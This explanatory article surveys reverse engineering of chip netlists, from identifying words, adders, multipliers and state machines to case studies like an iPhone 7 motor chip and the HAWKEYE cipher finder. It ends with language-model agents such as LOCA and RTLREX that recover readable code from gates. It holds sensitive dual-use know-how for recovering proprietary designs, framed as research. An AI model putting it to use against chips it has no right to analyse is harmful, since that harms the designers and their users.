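| ae18 processor | 3,466 | 1,094 | 65% |
| 16-bit MIPS-like processor | 6,986 | 4,380 | 93% |
| 8051 microcontroller | 8,164 | 2,748 | 76% |
| Floating-point unit | 14,291 | 3,097 | 73% |

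No run took much more than three minutes. The methods worked best on the three largest designs because a larger share of their gates belongs to a regular datapath rather than to irregular control logic, which the methods were not meant to identify.

The large chip on which the counter search ran out of time was a system-on-chip, which contains a processor and several other units. More than half of its 375,090 logic elements were buffers, delays and pairs of inverters that have no effect on the logic. Removing them and other redundant gates left 168,730, and the program placed 68% of those in components. The whole analysis took a little over two hours.

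The 68% coverage depended partly on the chip's datasheet, which mentioned a display controller. The researchers therefore wrote a special search for the circuit that reads the picture from memory. That circuit accounted for more than 12,000 gates, or about 7% of the total. Coverage also overstates understanding, because a gate counts as covered if it belongs to a multiplexer, even if nobody knows what the multiplexer chooses between or why. The program listed about 4,900 components for this chip, which is far fewer than its 168,730 gates but still a lot for a person to read.

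A newer approach, used by GNN-RE, is to train a graph neural network to label each gate with the operation it belongs to. ReIGNN uses the same kind of model to classify flip-flops. GNN-RE needs no solver and no separate step for cutting out blocks, and a network can in principle recognise versions of an adder that are not in its training set. As with ReBERT's groupings, the analyst still has to check the predictions separately.

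Karadağ and colleagues criticise evaluations on unoptimised netlists, in which synthesis has not merged logic across module boundaries. Every gate in such a netlist belongs to one module, so it has one correct label. After merging, a single gate may be part of both an adder and the comparator next to it, and its correct label is unclear. High accuracy on unmerged netlists is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the netlist of a finished chip.

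### Solving for a formula

Library matching fails when a block computes something like 3 + 2*a* − *b*, because no library has a component for that. But if the analyst suspects the output is an arithmetic expression, a few tests can determine its coefficients.

Let *a*, *b* and the output *y* be four-bit words whose bit orders are known. A four-bit word can only hold the numbers 0 to 15, so all arithmetic is modulo 16, meaning that the result wraps round to 0 after 15. Suppose the circuit gives these outputs:

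| *a* | *b* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first row gives the constant, 3. Setting *a* to 1 adds 2 and setting *b* to 1 subtracts 1, so their coefficients appear to be 2 and −1, where −1 is the same as 15 modulo 16. The simplest formula that fits is *y* = 3 + 2*a* − *b*.

Setting both inputs to 1 tests for a product term. The formula predicts 4. If the circuit gives 9 instead, the extra 5 suggests a term 5*ab*, which the first three tests could not have revealed because *ab* was 0 in all of them. Testing for squares requires larger values, since *a* and *a*² are equal when *a* is 0 or 1. For example, 3 + *a* + *a*² − *b* fits the table equally well, but at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 it predicts 9, while the original formula predicts 7.

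Even complete data would fit more than one formula. The expression 8*a*² + 8*a* is a multiple of 16 for every whole number *a*, so adding it to the formula doesn't change the result modulo 16. An analyst can therefore recover only an equivalent formula, preferably a short one, just as they can recover only an equivalent of the designer's code.

*RTLREX* describes two programs that use this kind of fitting on circuits from a 2022 contest held by ICCAD, a conference on computer-aided design. The contest asked entrants to turn gate-level netlists into readable arithmetic code. One of the programs, Hybrid-DATE, first examines which inputs each output bit depends on and rewrites the bit's logic as an XOR of AND terms. This suggests the form of the expression but not its coefficients. The program also looks for inputs that switch between different operations. It then runs random simulations to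 get a set of linear equations and solves them for the coefficients by Gaussian elimination. If it has misjudged the form, no choice of coefficients will be right.

WolFEx relies less on guessing an expression's form in advance. It can translate the gates into polynomials and simplify these into operations on words, or fit linear coefficients as in the example. It can also use symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a sample of inputs and outputs. An equivalence check then looks for an input on which the formula fails, and WolFEx adds any such input to the sample and searches again. Finally, it rewrites the formula in a shorter form. Neither program recovered every circuit in the contest set, though the later RTLREX, which adds a language model, reports recovering all 30.

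### Multipliers and timeouts

When Soeken and colleagues checked their matches, the solver proved each one in less than a second, except for the multipliers. For a 16-bit multiplier, their program found the correct match in 0.1 seconds, but the equivalence check had not finished after an hour.

A multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, which takes 256 AND gates for two 16-bit numbers, then shifts the results into place and adds them. Designers can arrange these additions in many ways, such as adding the rows one after another or adding the bits in each column with a tree of small adders.

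To prove that two ordinary adders match, a checker can often show that the lowest carries agree, use this to show that the next carries agree, and build a long proof from these easy steps. Two multipliers that add in different orders share few intermediate values, so the checker may have none to compare and then has to reason about the whole circuit at once. Dividing the problem by output bit is also hard, because most of the middle bits of the product depend on a large share of the input bits.

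Algebra offers a way round this. A bit is a number that is either 0 or 1, so a polynomial can represent each gate. An AND gate computes *xy*, and an XOR gate computes *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. A half adder, which adds two bits, uses the XOR for the sum and the AND for the carry. The carry is worth twice as much as the sum, so the total is

```
2xy + (x + y - 2xy) = x + y
```

The product terms cancel, which proves that the half adder works. A checker can do the same for a whole multiplier by starting at the outputs and replacing each wire with the polynomial of its gate until only the inputs remain. If the circuit is correct, the result is the product of the two input numbers. But the cancellation depends on keeping each sum together with its carry. When optimisation has obscured the half adders, the polynomials can become enormous before anything cancels. Karadağ and colleagues list several methods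 that first try to restore the half adders.

When a solver reaches its time limit, the analyst still doesn't know whether the circuits agree. A counterexample may exist in a part of the search space that the solver had not reached. Even an hour without finding a difference is weak evidence that the circuits agree, because a solver that stalls on a correct multiplier would stall in much the same way on a subtly wrong one.

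This has affected published results. According to *RTLREX*, the published version of WolFEx reports success if its equivalence check finds no counterexample before the time limit. The formulas accepted this way may well all be correct, and *RTLREX*, which presents a rival program, doesn't claim to have found a wrong one. But a success rate that counts timeouts includes unproven recoveries. Timeouts are most likely on circuits with a lot of multiplication, where a proof would be most useful.

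### From next-state logic to a state graph

Control logic needs a different kind of description. Each design has its own finite state machine, so an analyst can't recognise it by comparing it with a library. The analyst wants its *state graph*, a diagram of the states the machine can be in and the conditions for moving between them.

Suppose an analyst has identified two flip-flops, `s1` and `s0`, as the state of a small machine, and their logic cones compute

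```
s0' = (NOT s1 AND NOT s0 AND go) OR (s0 AND NOT full)
s1' = (s0 AND full) OR (s1 AND NOT done)
```

where the prime again marks the value after the next clock tick. After a reset, both bits are 0. In state 00, both formulas give 0 unless `go` is 1, in which case the machine moves to 01. It stays in 01 until `full` is 1 and then moves to 10, where it remains until `done` is 1 and it returns to 00:

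| State | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | `go` = 0 | 00 |
| 00 | `go` = 1 | 01 |
| 01 | `full` = 0 | 01 |
| 01 | `full` = 1 | 10 |
| 10 | `done` = 0 | 10 |
| 10 | `done` = 1 | 00 |

Two bits can represent four states, but no path leads from the reset state to 11, so 11 is not in the graph. This could be the machine from the first section that waits, loads and sends. In a real netlist, `go`, `full` and `done` would have no names either, and the analyst would have to trace them to their sources to learn what the machine waits for.

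For a machine this small, a program can try every input in every state. With 20 state bits and 20 inputs, there could be about a trillion combinations, but a SAT solver can avoid trying most of them. The program keeps a list of known states and uses the solver to find an input that leads from one of them to a state not on the list. It adds each new state and repeats the search until the solver proves that no such input exists, which means the list is complete. Karadağ and colleagues also mention programs that use decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of logical functions, or tools originally made to generate factory tests.

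The result depends on choosing the right flip-flops. If the analyst mistakenly includes an eight-bit counter, the three states above could become as many as 768, and the simple cycle would be hard to see. The graph may also contain moves that never happen on the chip, because the program lets `go`, `full` and `done` take any values, while the surrounding circuit may never produce some combinations.

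### A sea of modules

Engineers sometimes call a flat netlist a "sea of gates". After all this work, an analyst has what Karadağ and colleagues call a "sea of modules". The analyst has found the word boundaries, named many of the blocks and recovered a state graph for the control logic, but may still not know what the circuit is for.

A circuit can multiply two numbers without containing a multiplier block. One such circuit has an adder, two shift registers, a register for a running total and a counter. At each clock tick, it checks the lowest bit of the first shift register and, if the bit is 1, adds the contents of the second to the total. It then shifts the first register right and the second left. After 32 ticks, the total is the product of the two numbers that the shift registers held at the start. A search for multiplier blocks would find nothing in this circuit. Even if the program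 identified every component and proved each identification correct, the analyst would still have to work out the multiplication from the order in which the components act.

To understand how the modules work together, the analyst has to combine the state graph with the datapath. This shows that one state clears the total, another stores the adder's output in it, and the counter determines when to stop. Karadağ and colleagues report that researchers rarely address this step explicitly. Most published methods find words and identify modules, although many applications, such as looking for vulnerabilities, require knowing how the modules interact.

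Recognised components make that understanding easier to reach. Subramanyan and colleagues' program found counters in the on-chip router, two of which held the positions of the first and last entries in a queue. The program could prove that they counted, but the researchers worked out that there was a queue by looking at the surrounding gates, which the program had not identified.

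## How much of a real chip has been explained this way?

Analysts have explained a few small circuits almost completely. Ten of them make up ISCAS-85, a set of netlists that researchers have used since 1985 to compare programs for testing chips. The smallest has 160 gates and the largest 3,512. Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes, at the University of Michigan, worked backwards from these gates to a readable design. Their website, *ISCAS High-Level Models*, accompanies their 1999 article and gives annotated diagrams and working code for all ten circuits. Subramanyan and colleagues describe the Michigan researchers' approach as a strategy for a human analyst, who looks for repeated blocks with the same structure.

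The results explain how circuits work as well as what parts they contain. *High-Level Model of c3540* explains how 1,669 gates perform arithmetic on decimal digits, each stored in four bits. The circuit adds 6 to each digit of the first number, adds the second number, and then subtracts 6 from any digit that did not produce a carry. To add 7 and 5, it computes 7 + 6 + 5 = 18, which overflows four bits and leaves 2 with a carry of 1, giving 12. To add 2 and 3, it computes 2 + 6 + 3 = 11, which produces no carry, so it subtracts 6 to get 5. Identifying the gates only as an adder would not explain why the circuit adds and subtracts 6.

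In another circuit, the analysts found two identical adders with identical inputs. *c2670 Benchmark Circuit* explains this as the kind of redundancy engineers use in fault-tolerant systems. The iPhone chip also contained duplicate gates, but Klix's team treated those as by-products of synthesis and deleted them. An analyst can't tell from a circuit's function which kind of duplicate it contains, because removing either kind leaves the outputs unchanged.

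Several things made the analysts' work easier. According to *ISCAS-85 C6288 16x16 Multiplier*, people already knew that c6288 was a multiplier, and the reverse engineering showed how its 2,406 gates form a grid of 240 small adders. The largest circuit, which *High-Level Model of c7552* describes as a 34-bit adder and comparator with parity checking, is also very regular. No ISCAS-85 circuit contains a flip-flop, so the analysts never had to work out what a circuit does over time.

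### Months of work on a phone chip

The iPhone 7 chip that Klix and colleagues studied has 5,046 gates, not many more than the largest ISCAS-85 circuit, but 1,342 of them are flip-flops. Before looking at any gates, the team had learned from leaked circuit-board plans, the phone's firmware and Apple's patents that the chip controlled the vibration motor, and they wanted to find out exactly how.

Splitting up complex gates and removing redundant ones left 5,496 gates, which the team sorted into structures:

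| Structure | Gates | How the team found them |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 1,342 | Automatically |
| Multiplexers | 1,217 | Automatically |
| Arithmetic | 692 | Automatically |
| Other datapath logic | 688 | By hand |
| Control logic | 631 | By hand |
| Unassigned | 926 | |

Programs therefore sorted 59% of the gates into groups, and people sorted another 24%. The team couldn't check these groups against a correct answer because Apple's design is secret.

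In the control logic, more than 5,000 gates formed a single strongly connected component, and the team often could not separate the state machines even by hand. They stopped trying and instead recorded the signals going in and out of the chip while it ran, using a small adapter board mounted between it and the phone. They then fed the recorded inputs into a simulation of the netlist, which showed the value of every wire at every clock tick, including which way each multiplexer was set.

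Four units did almost all the arithmetic, each multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. For each step, the team noted which operation a unit performed and traced its inputs back to a register, a memory, another unit or a pin of the chip. They turned the resulting equations into a Python script, and the script's outputs matched the recorded ones.

None of them could explain what the equations were for, so they gave the script to an expert in signal processing, who needed no knowledge of netlists. The chip compares the motor's actual movement with the desired movement and adjusts the drive signal to reduce the difference. The script also revealed small design choices, such as how the chip carries rounding remainders from one step to the next.

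This is the fullest public account of a commercial chip design among the cases here, but it has gaps. The script describes the calculations the chip performed while the team was recording, so it may leave out any mode the phone never entered during that time. Matching the recorded outputs would not reveal such an omission, but an equivalence proof would have. The team also never produced separate state graphs for the control logic.

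The work took the team months, mostly because, they say, they had to build their own tools, including the simulator. They also spent many weeks reading simulation results by hand, and later automated the tracing. For the line `q <= sel ? b : a` from the first section, the new program reads the value of `sel` from the simulation but leaves `a` and `b` as symbols. If `sel` was 1 when `q` last changed, the program replaces `q` with `b`, ignores `a`, then goes back to the tick when `b` last changed and repeats. On the iPhone chip, this cut several weeks of tracing to a few days.

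Klix and colleagues tested the improved tools on an open-source signal-processing circuit of 1,044 gates, where they could check the result against a known answer, and recovered its algorithm in a few days. An expert who didn't know what the circuit was drew a block diagram from the recovered code, and it largely matched the official one. This is better evidence than the iPhone case, though the circuit is smaller and almost entirely arithmetic. Depending on the test design, the team's tools could prove that 1% to 91% of the combinational gates (those that store nothing) were arithmetic. Processors were at the low end because they use the bits of a register in many different ways and have more control logic.

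### Finding ciphers among 424,341 gates

HAWKEYE, the tool by Leander and colleagues, works on much larger netlists but searches only for symmetric ciphers and related circuits, such as hash functions. These include secret designs that no library contains.

A typical cipher circuit stores a value, called its state, and scrambles it repeatedly with the same logic. HAWKEYE starts from one flip-flop and counts how many flip-flops its signal can reach in exactly one clock tick, then in two, and so on. Starting from a bit of the state in one AES circuit, it counted 32, 128 and 128. The signal spreads quickly because a good cipher makes every bit depend on every other. It then stops spreading because a secure cipher must not let a half-scrambled state leak into the rest of the chip. When the count levels off at 40 or more, HAWKEYE reports the group of flip-flops it reached as a candidate.

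The finished ciphertext has to leave the circuit, and the search could follow it out. HAWKEYE prevents this by following only flip-flops with the same control inputs, or by keeping only those that lie on loops with one another. The search is fast because it never evaluates what the gates compute.

Leander and colleagues tested HAWKEYE on OpenTitan, the open-source security chip also used to test DANA. They synthesised the netlist themselves, so it had none of the errors of one rebuilt from photographs, and they left out the optional protections against side-channel attacks, which HAWKEYE isn't designed to handle. Running on a laptop, HAWKEYE searched the 424,341 gates in 44.3 seconds and returned 25 candidates. Twelve were cryptographic, counting random number generators, and they included the chip's major ciphers and hash functions. The other 13 were mostly counters, state machines and error-correcting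 circuits, which also feed back into themselves. Adding the loop test removed four of these and took another 2.3 seconds.

HAWKEYE missed several copies of the PRINCE cipher that compute every round at once, without storing a state between rounds. It also found only 640 of the 1,600 flip-flops that hold the state of one hash function. It may have missed other circuits too, since some of those it found are not in OpenTitan's official documentation, and checking the whole netlist by hand was not feasible.

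OpenTitan's netlist is 84 times the size of the iPhone chip's, but HAWKEYE explains very little of it. The tool locates the ciphers and can identify AES by extracting its substitution table and looking it up in a database. It doesn't show how the processor works or what the rest of the chip does. Klix and colleagues had to understand most of the iPhone chip's datapath because they wanted to know what the whole circuit computed, and they couldn't have learned that from any single structural pattern.

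HAWKEYE also depends on ciphers having that pattern, which designers can't easily remove because ciphers need it for security. Even so, Leander and colleagues expect that a designer who knew about the tool could defeat it, for instance by moving the substitution tables into memory, and that someone could then adapt the tool. Finding another kind of hidden circuit would require a different pattern, and there might not be one as reliable.

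### Four steps, and a crowd at the first two

Karadağ and colleagues divide netlist analysis into four steps. *Partitioning* groups gates into words, registers or larger blocks. *Module identification* determines what each block does. *Algorithmic recovery* works out what the blocks compute together over time, and *sensemaking* interprets that computation in context. In the iPhone study, algorithmic recovery produced the Python script, and the signal-processing expert did the sensemaking.

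They found 77 papers on netlist analysis, and most of the methods in them address partitioning or module identification. They cite only the iPhone study for sensemaking. They also report that some of the main difficulties in the newest papers already appear in a 1999 paper, and that researchers rarely build on one another's methods. The papers are often too short to help, and 50 of the 77 are eight pages or shorter.

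Since so much depends on the analyst, researchers have begun to study how analysts work. Wiesen, Becker and colleagues examined how people solve these problems in *The Anatomy of Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2023), and Karadağ and colleagues call for more such work so that tools can make better use of human expertise. Klix and colleagues describe how they noticed a repeated pattern by eye, wrote a program to find the other instances, then inspected and corrected its output. Each stage relied on the one before, and they sometimes could not trace a mistake back to its source. They compare parts of the work to "groping in the dark". Solver proofs that certain blocks were adders gave them the first result they could rely on, and they later used the recorded outputs to check the result as a whole.

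They did this work in HAL, an open-source program that displays a netlist as a graph and lets analysts add their own tools. DANA and HAWKEYE are both HAL plugins, and the iPhone team added the simulator. HAL has gained some users, but Karadağ and colleagues say it is still far from widely adopted, and that hardware has nothing like the shared tools built around Ghidra, a free program for reverse engineering software.

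### Assumptions that real chips break

Many published methods would struggle on a real chip because they assume that part of the problem is already solved. They usually assume an error-free netlist, but a single misread wire can change the function of every logic cone it belongs to. Klix and colleagues note that simulation is sensitive to such errors. They could use it because their netlist came from an FPGA's configuration file, not from photographs.

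Some methods for identifying modules also assume perfect partitioning, meaning that each block contains exactly the right gates. If the analyst leaves one carry gate out of an adder, the remaining block is no longer an adder, so it will fail the equivalence check and the analyst may never discover the adder. Other methods assume that the analyst already knows how the block's wires match those of the library component. A method's published accuracy therefore may not hold when its input comes from another program that makes mistakes.

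Even getting the netlist is difficult with modern chips. Of the 79 papers on extracting circuits from physical chips that Karadağ and colleagues compared, 39 did not state which manufacturing process they covered. The four papers on more recent processes, mentioned in the first section, cover transistors built as raised fins, which manufacturers introduced around 2012. By the time those papers appeared, the most advanced factories had moved on to another transistor design. Academic researchers therefore can't properly check the newest chips, either to recover the design or to look for Trojans in the images.

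Researchers have no error-free method for the older chips either. Dust can hide a wire, and uneven etching can leave material behind or remove part of a layer. Image-recognition software trained on one chip often does badly on another because materials and shapes differ. A laboratory may need several copies of a chip to get a perfect result, since preparing one destroys it.

Several FPGA papers claim to have decoded a configuration format with 100% accuracy but tested it only on tiny circuits, in one case a three-bit adder. Such tests use very little of the format, so they can miss gaps like those the iPhone team had to repair on a larger design.

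### Seven papers out of 187

Karadağ and colleagues looked for the software and data behind all 187 papers in their survey to see how much of the literature others could reproduce. The survey covers chip imaging and FPGAs as well as netlists, but excludes papers mainly about Trojans or about hiding a circuit's function. Only 31 papers claimed to offer public materials, and two of those shared the same set, leaving 30 sets to examine.

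Five sets were inaccessible, including the tools from Gascón's and Soeken's teams for matching blocks with known components. Of the rest, 20 included software that could run, but only six programs ran without adjustments. Two student assistants, supervised by senior researchers, spent about six hours on each set without help from the original authors. Eighteen papers had both working tools and specific results to test, and the assistants reproduced at least some key results for seven of them.

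The 4% that Karadağ and colleagues report is seven papers out of 187, but this does not mean that the other 96% are wrong. The assistants could not test the 156 papers that had no public materials. Most of the 11 failures among the testable papers had mundane causes, such as a missing netlist or a missing program for computing the scores. DANA failed for this kind of reason, so its failure is weak evidence against its published results.

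The iPhone study and HAWKEYE are both among the seven. This supports them, but it isn't fully independent confirmation, because Speith and Paar co-wrote both papers and the survey, which Klix also co-wrote. Paar co-wrote the DANA and HAL papers too. Much of the best public evidence on how far netlist analysis can go therefore comes from one group of collaborators in Bochum, Germany.

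## Can language models recover a design from its gates?

On the iPhone chip, people had to guess what groups of gates were for and write that in readable form. Language models can write RTL from a description in English, so researchers have started using them for reverse engineering as well. A model's guesses are often wrong, but a wrong guess does little harm if an equivalence checker can reject it.

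### First attempts, judged by simulation

The simplest approach, which Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) took in *Gate-Breaker*, is to put the whole netlist into a prompt and ask for readable code. As Efe and colleagues describe it, Gate-Breaker hides the names of internal wires but keeps those of the circuit's inputs and outputs. It accepts answers that pass a *testbench*, a program that feeds the circuit chosen inputs and checks the outputs, then scores them by how closely their structure resembles that of the designer's code. According to *RTLREX*, fewer answers passed on the more complex circuits.

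Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEDA*, trained a separate network to label each gate as part of an adder, subtractor, multiplier, comparator or controller, and added these labels to the netlist before giving it to a language model. The labels were 97% accurate. On nine arithmetic circuits averaging about 67 gates, DeepSeek-V3 wrote code that passed the testbench in 69% of attempts with the labels and 16% without them.

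A testbench covers only some of the inputs, so code that fails on a rare input can still pass. Writing one also requires knowing what the circuit should do, and an analyst with an unknown chip doesn't know that. Asking another language model to judge the answer can't replace a testbench. GPT-4o scored each of GenEDA's answers for similarity to the original code, and on one circuit the average score was 0.91 out of 1 even though all five answers had failed the testbench.

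Fang and colleagues also trained models to describe circuits in English. The models received the circuit's signal names, which in the published example include `csr_reg_pmp_3_addr`. Engineers use "csr" for control and status registers and "pmp" for physical memory protection, and the model's description mentions both. The model could have got much of that from the names alone, and a flat netlist would not contain those names.

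### One agent for each piece of the circuit

Efe and colleagues designed LOCA (Logic Cone Attack) for someone who has a netlist but no specification, testbench or working chip. They replaced every name, including those of inputs and outputs, with a meaningless label and reduced the logic to gates with at most two inputs. LOCA relies on *agents*, language models that can run other programs and act on the results.

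Ordinary software first divides the netlist into pieces. It traces the logic cone of every flip-flop and output, then groups related flip-flops by their control signals and connections, much as DANA does. Each piece contains one group of flip-flops and all the logic that determines their next values.

The piece for the four-bit counter from the section on words and registers has four XOR gates and three AND gates. If a gate feeds several groups, each group's piece gets its own copy. The software splits any piece with more than 600 gates but tries to keep related bit slices, such as an adder's carry chain, together.

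Each piece goes to a separate agent that never sees the rest of the netlist. The prompt asks for compact code, and for the counter a good answer would be:

```
if (en) q <= q + 1;
```

An equivalence checker compares this code with the seven gates. If it returns a counterexample, the agent can try up to two more times. If the agent still fails, LOCA keeps the original gates, so a bad answer makes the final code longer but never wrong.

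The checker usually lets the flip-flops take any values, including combinations that never occur on the chip. This keeps the proof small but can reject code that is correct for every combination that does occur. For example, if a machine's three states are stored as 001, 010 and 100, a sensible description of it might be wrong only for 011, which the machine never reaches. In such cases LOCA uses a sequential check, which considers only the states the machine can reach from reset.

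More agents then combine related pieces into modules, decide over up to eight rounds whether to merge modules further, and try to remove repeated logic. LOCA rejects any change that fails a sequential check. A script picks the passing version with the fewest operators, and a final sequential check compares it with the original netlist.

The proof does not cover the names in the recovered code. In one example, an agent chose `phase`, `shift_en` and `chain`. These names are helpful if they are right, but the code would still pass the proof if a register's name had nothing to do with its function.

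### How much shorter does the code have to be?

Since a gate-by-gate copy of the netlist would pass every one of these checks, Efe and colleagues also measure how many Boolean operators (AND, OR, XOR and NOT) the new code has removed:

```
R = 1 - (Boolean operators in the answer / Boolean operators in the netlist)
```

The counter's netlist has seven such operators. A copy also has seven, so its R is 0%, while the one-line version has none, so its R is 100%. Efe and colleagues count a circuit as recovered, or *lifted*, if the code is proven equivalent and R is above 60%. They fixed this threshold before the main runs and never told the models about it.

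One weakness of R is that a table listing the counter's 16 values and what follows each one would score 100% without any mention of counting, because it contains no Boolean operators. Efe and colleagues checked for this and found that table entries and similar constructs never amounted to more than 9% of the netlist's gate count. LOCA still recovered as many circuits when they counted every kind of operator instead of only Boolean ones.

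They also tested whether ordinary synthesis software could shorten the code without a language model. On five circuits, the software's shortest proven code had 2.3 to 9.9 times as many operators as the designer's. Wherever they compared the software with a successful LOCA result, LOCA's code had at most 39% as many operators as the software's.

### What LOCA recovered

The main test used 21 model-circuit pairs. LOCA recovered the circuit at least once in 17 of them. Giving the model the whole netlist worked in 6, including one that succeeded only with a reconstruction of Gate-Breaker's prompt. LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 individual runs, while the standard whole-netlist prompt succeeded in 7 of 152 replies.

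Efe and colleagues had used most of these circuits while developing LOCA's prompts. They therefore also chose five they had not used, two of them unpublished, before running the final version. The results below use two models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and one from OpenAI, GPT-6.1-sol:

| Model | Main circuits, LOCA | Main circuits, whole netlist | New circuits, LOCA | New circuits, whole netlist |
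|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 62 of 80 | 1 of 104 | 20 of 25 | 20 of 50 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 of 24 | 4 of 33 | 13 of 15 | 36 of 50 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 34 of 50 |

The models worked on different sets of main circuits, so those columns can't be used to rank them. The new circuits are a fairer test of LOCA, and on them it helps much less than in the headline figures. Sonnet and GPT-6.1-sol recovered most of the new circuits without it. An attacker can ask a model many times and check every reply, so a method that works two times in three may be good enough.

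LOCA is cheap compared with a team of engineers. The median cost of a run was between 4 and 71 cents with Haiku, a small and inexpensive model, and between about $1.40 and $8.30 with Sonnet, depending on the circuit.

LOCA makes many calls to the model and gets feedback from a checker, which alone might explain its better results. To test this, Efe and colleagues gave a single Haiku agent the whole netlist, the same checker and a budget equal to the cost of a typical LOCA run. On seven circuits, the agent succeeded in 3 of 21 sessions, while LOCA succeeded in 62 of 70 runs. The agent did not always spend its full budget, and on three of the circuits it spent much less.

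### Where the cuts go

LOCA might also have won because small pieces are easier to read than a large netlist. To find out, Efe and colleagues had Sonnet work on two circuits, of 890 and 1,235 gates, and changed only how they divided the netlist. They tried these alternatives:

- **Balanced partitions** divide the gates into pieces of similar size while cutting few wires. These pieces were about as large as LOCA's.
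- **Unbalanced partitions** also cut few wires but allow the sizes to vary more.
- **Community detection** looks for clusters of gates with more connections inside the cluster than to the rest of the circuit.
- **Register cuts** keep all the logic for each flip-flop's next value but don't group related flip-flops.

None of the alternatives recovered either circuit, though Efe and colleagues tried register cuts on only the smaller one. Balanced partitions produced near-copies of the gates, even with feedback from a checker. In all 12 runs with unbalanced partitions or community detection, the code was proven correct but removed at most 30% of the Boolean operators. Register cuts did better, removing between 33% and 49%. Sonnet removed at most 47% on the smaller circuit when given the whole netlist and a list of register dependencies.

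Sonnet recovered the smaller circuit in 5 of 6 runs and the larger one in 3 of 3 when it was given LOCA's grouped cones and a proof was required for each.

The counter shows why the position of the cuts matters. Suppose a cut puts its three ANDs in one piece and its four XORs in another. An agent can describe either piece correctly, but three ANDs can't be written more briefly, and nothing in that piece suggests counting. A register cut is better, but the agent given `q3` sees only that the bit flips when `en` and the three lower bits are 1. An agent needs to see all four bits together to write `q + 1`. Checking can't recover the addition once the bits are separated, because the checker can only compare an answer with the piece it came from.

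This is strong evidence, but only about two circuits and one model. Good cuts were also not enough by themselves. The full version of LOCA, in which agents work in parallel, recovered the smaller circuit in only 1 of 3 Sonnet runs and the larger in none. On the larger circuit, copies of shared logic remained after the final clean-up and kept R below the threshold. In the partition test, Sonnet had avoided this duplication by working through the cones one after another.

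When Sonnet received cones but nobody checked its rewrites with proofs, it recovered 1 of 9 small circuits, so LOCA's success also depends on the proofs. Interpretability researchers usually don't have a tool that can prove that their explanation of part of a network is correct.

### Did the models remember the designs?

Many of the test circuits are public, so a model may have seen the original code in training. Removing the names makes a circuit harder, but not impossible, to recognise. Efe and colleagues kept the agents off the web. They also changed the behaviour of one public circuit, a serial controller called sasc, in four places.

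Given the whole netlist, Sonnet recovered the original in 4 of 5 replies. On the changed version, it copied the gates in all 5 replies, which suggests that it had been remembering the public code. Haiku with LOCA succeeded on the changed version in 3 of 3 runs, so at least in this case LOCA did not depend on memory.

A similar test on an audio interface called ss_pcm gave a different result. Haiku recovered it from the whole netlist in 10 of 10 replies, and did just as well after Efe and colleagues changed its behaviour. When they then changed how the registers encoded their values but not the behaviour, Haiku succeeded in only 1 of 10 replies, while LOCA succeeded in 5 of 5 runs. Haiku apparently relied on a repeated pattern in the registers, much as the bit-slice methods do.

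### Is shorter code easier to understand?

Efe and colleagues tested this on b09, a controller with 105 gates. They prepared 42 versions of it, all proven equivalent, ranging from the raw netlist to the designer's own code. They then put 19 questions to Haiku about how the circuit behaves and checked the answers by simulation.

Haiku answered 44% of the questions correctly when R was below 20%, and between 82% and 87% when R was 40% or more. With the designer's code it scored 79%. Removing some of the gate-level detail helped a lot, but scores improved little once R passed 40%, so a higher R doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

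In another test, Haiku had to make a small change to two circuits. It succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts when it started from the recovered code and in 7 of 10 when it started from the netlist. These are too few attempts to conclude much from the difference.

Both tests used a language model as the reader, and people might find different code easy to read. The questions had answers that a simulation could check, but a correct answer about behaviour doesn't show that the reader can identify what the circuit is for, as the iPhone team found with their script.

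### Arithmetic with a proof for every circuit

*RTLREX* describes a system for a narrower problem, recovering circuits that have no flip-flops and whose input and output words are already known. The system recovered 30 contest circuits, ranging from 35 to 91,584 gates, and proved every description correct. The older programs Hybrid-DATE and WolFEx were reported to succeed on 23 and 26.

The language model relies heavily on fitting programs like those described earlier. It decides which to run and takes over when no formula fits. One of the circuits that neither older program could recover adds two inputs as part of a longer calculation, and the model's first reconstruction gave wrong outputs. The model then requested tests near the limits of the two inputs. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the result, but a sum of 512 contributed −512.

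A signed 10-bit number can hold values from −512 to 511, so adding 1 to 511 wraps round to −512. The circuit was evidently cutting the sum to 10 bits before using it. The model added this step, and the corrected description passed the equivalence check. Human analysts work similarly when they choose an experiment to decide between two explanations.

Proving the descriptions correct took almost as much ingenuity as finding them. An ordinary equivalence check was enough for 15 of the 30, but six needed the algebraic method in which the product terms cancel, and nine needed a combination of methods.

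The largest circuit has 830 input bits and computes the sum of 13 products. RTLREX could not compare its gates with that formula directly, so it built an intermediate circuit by rearranging the original's final additions into plainly laid-out adders. An ordinary check could prove that this circuit matched the original because the two shared most of their gates, and algebra proved that it matched the formula. The formula replaced 91,584 gates with 13 multiplications and 12 additions.

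Another experiment gives some idea of how much the specialised programs contribute. It used 100 complete truth tables, each with 8 to 16 input bits, instead of netlists. With general-purpose tools and a ten-minute limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol described 81 correctly, 74 of them in terms of words or numbers. With RTLREX's programs, the same model described all 100 correctly, 80 of them in those terms, and took less than half the time on average. For the other 20 tables, RTLREX produced correct Boolean logic but did not explain what the function was.

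RTLREX's perfect score on the contest circuits cannot be compared with LOCA's success rate. *RTLREX* reports one final description of each circuit rather than how often repeated runs succeed, and 12 of the 30 proofs needed extra procedures or higher limits than standard. LOCA had to handle stored state and had no information about which inputs belonged to the same word.

### How large a circuit?

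The largest circuit that the final version of LOCA recovered has 4,909 gates, about as many as the iPhone chip. Sonnet recovered it in one of four runs. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate part of an Intel 80386 processor in one of two runs, at a median cost of about $25.

Commercial chips are far larger. OpenTitan has about 20 times as many gates as the processor fragment, and many industrial netlists have millions. A slide by Fang and colleagues lists Apple's M3 Max at 92 billion transistors, though a gate uses several transistors.

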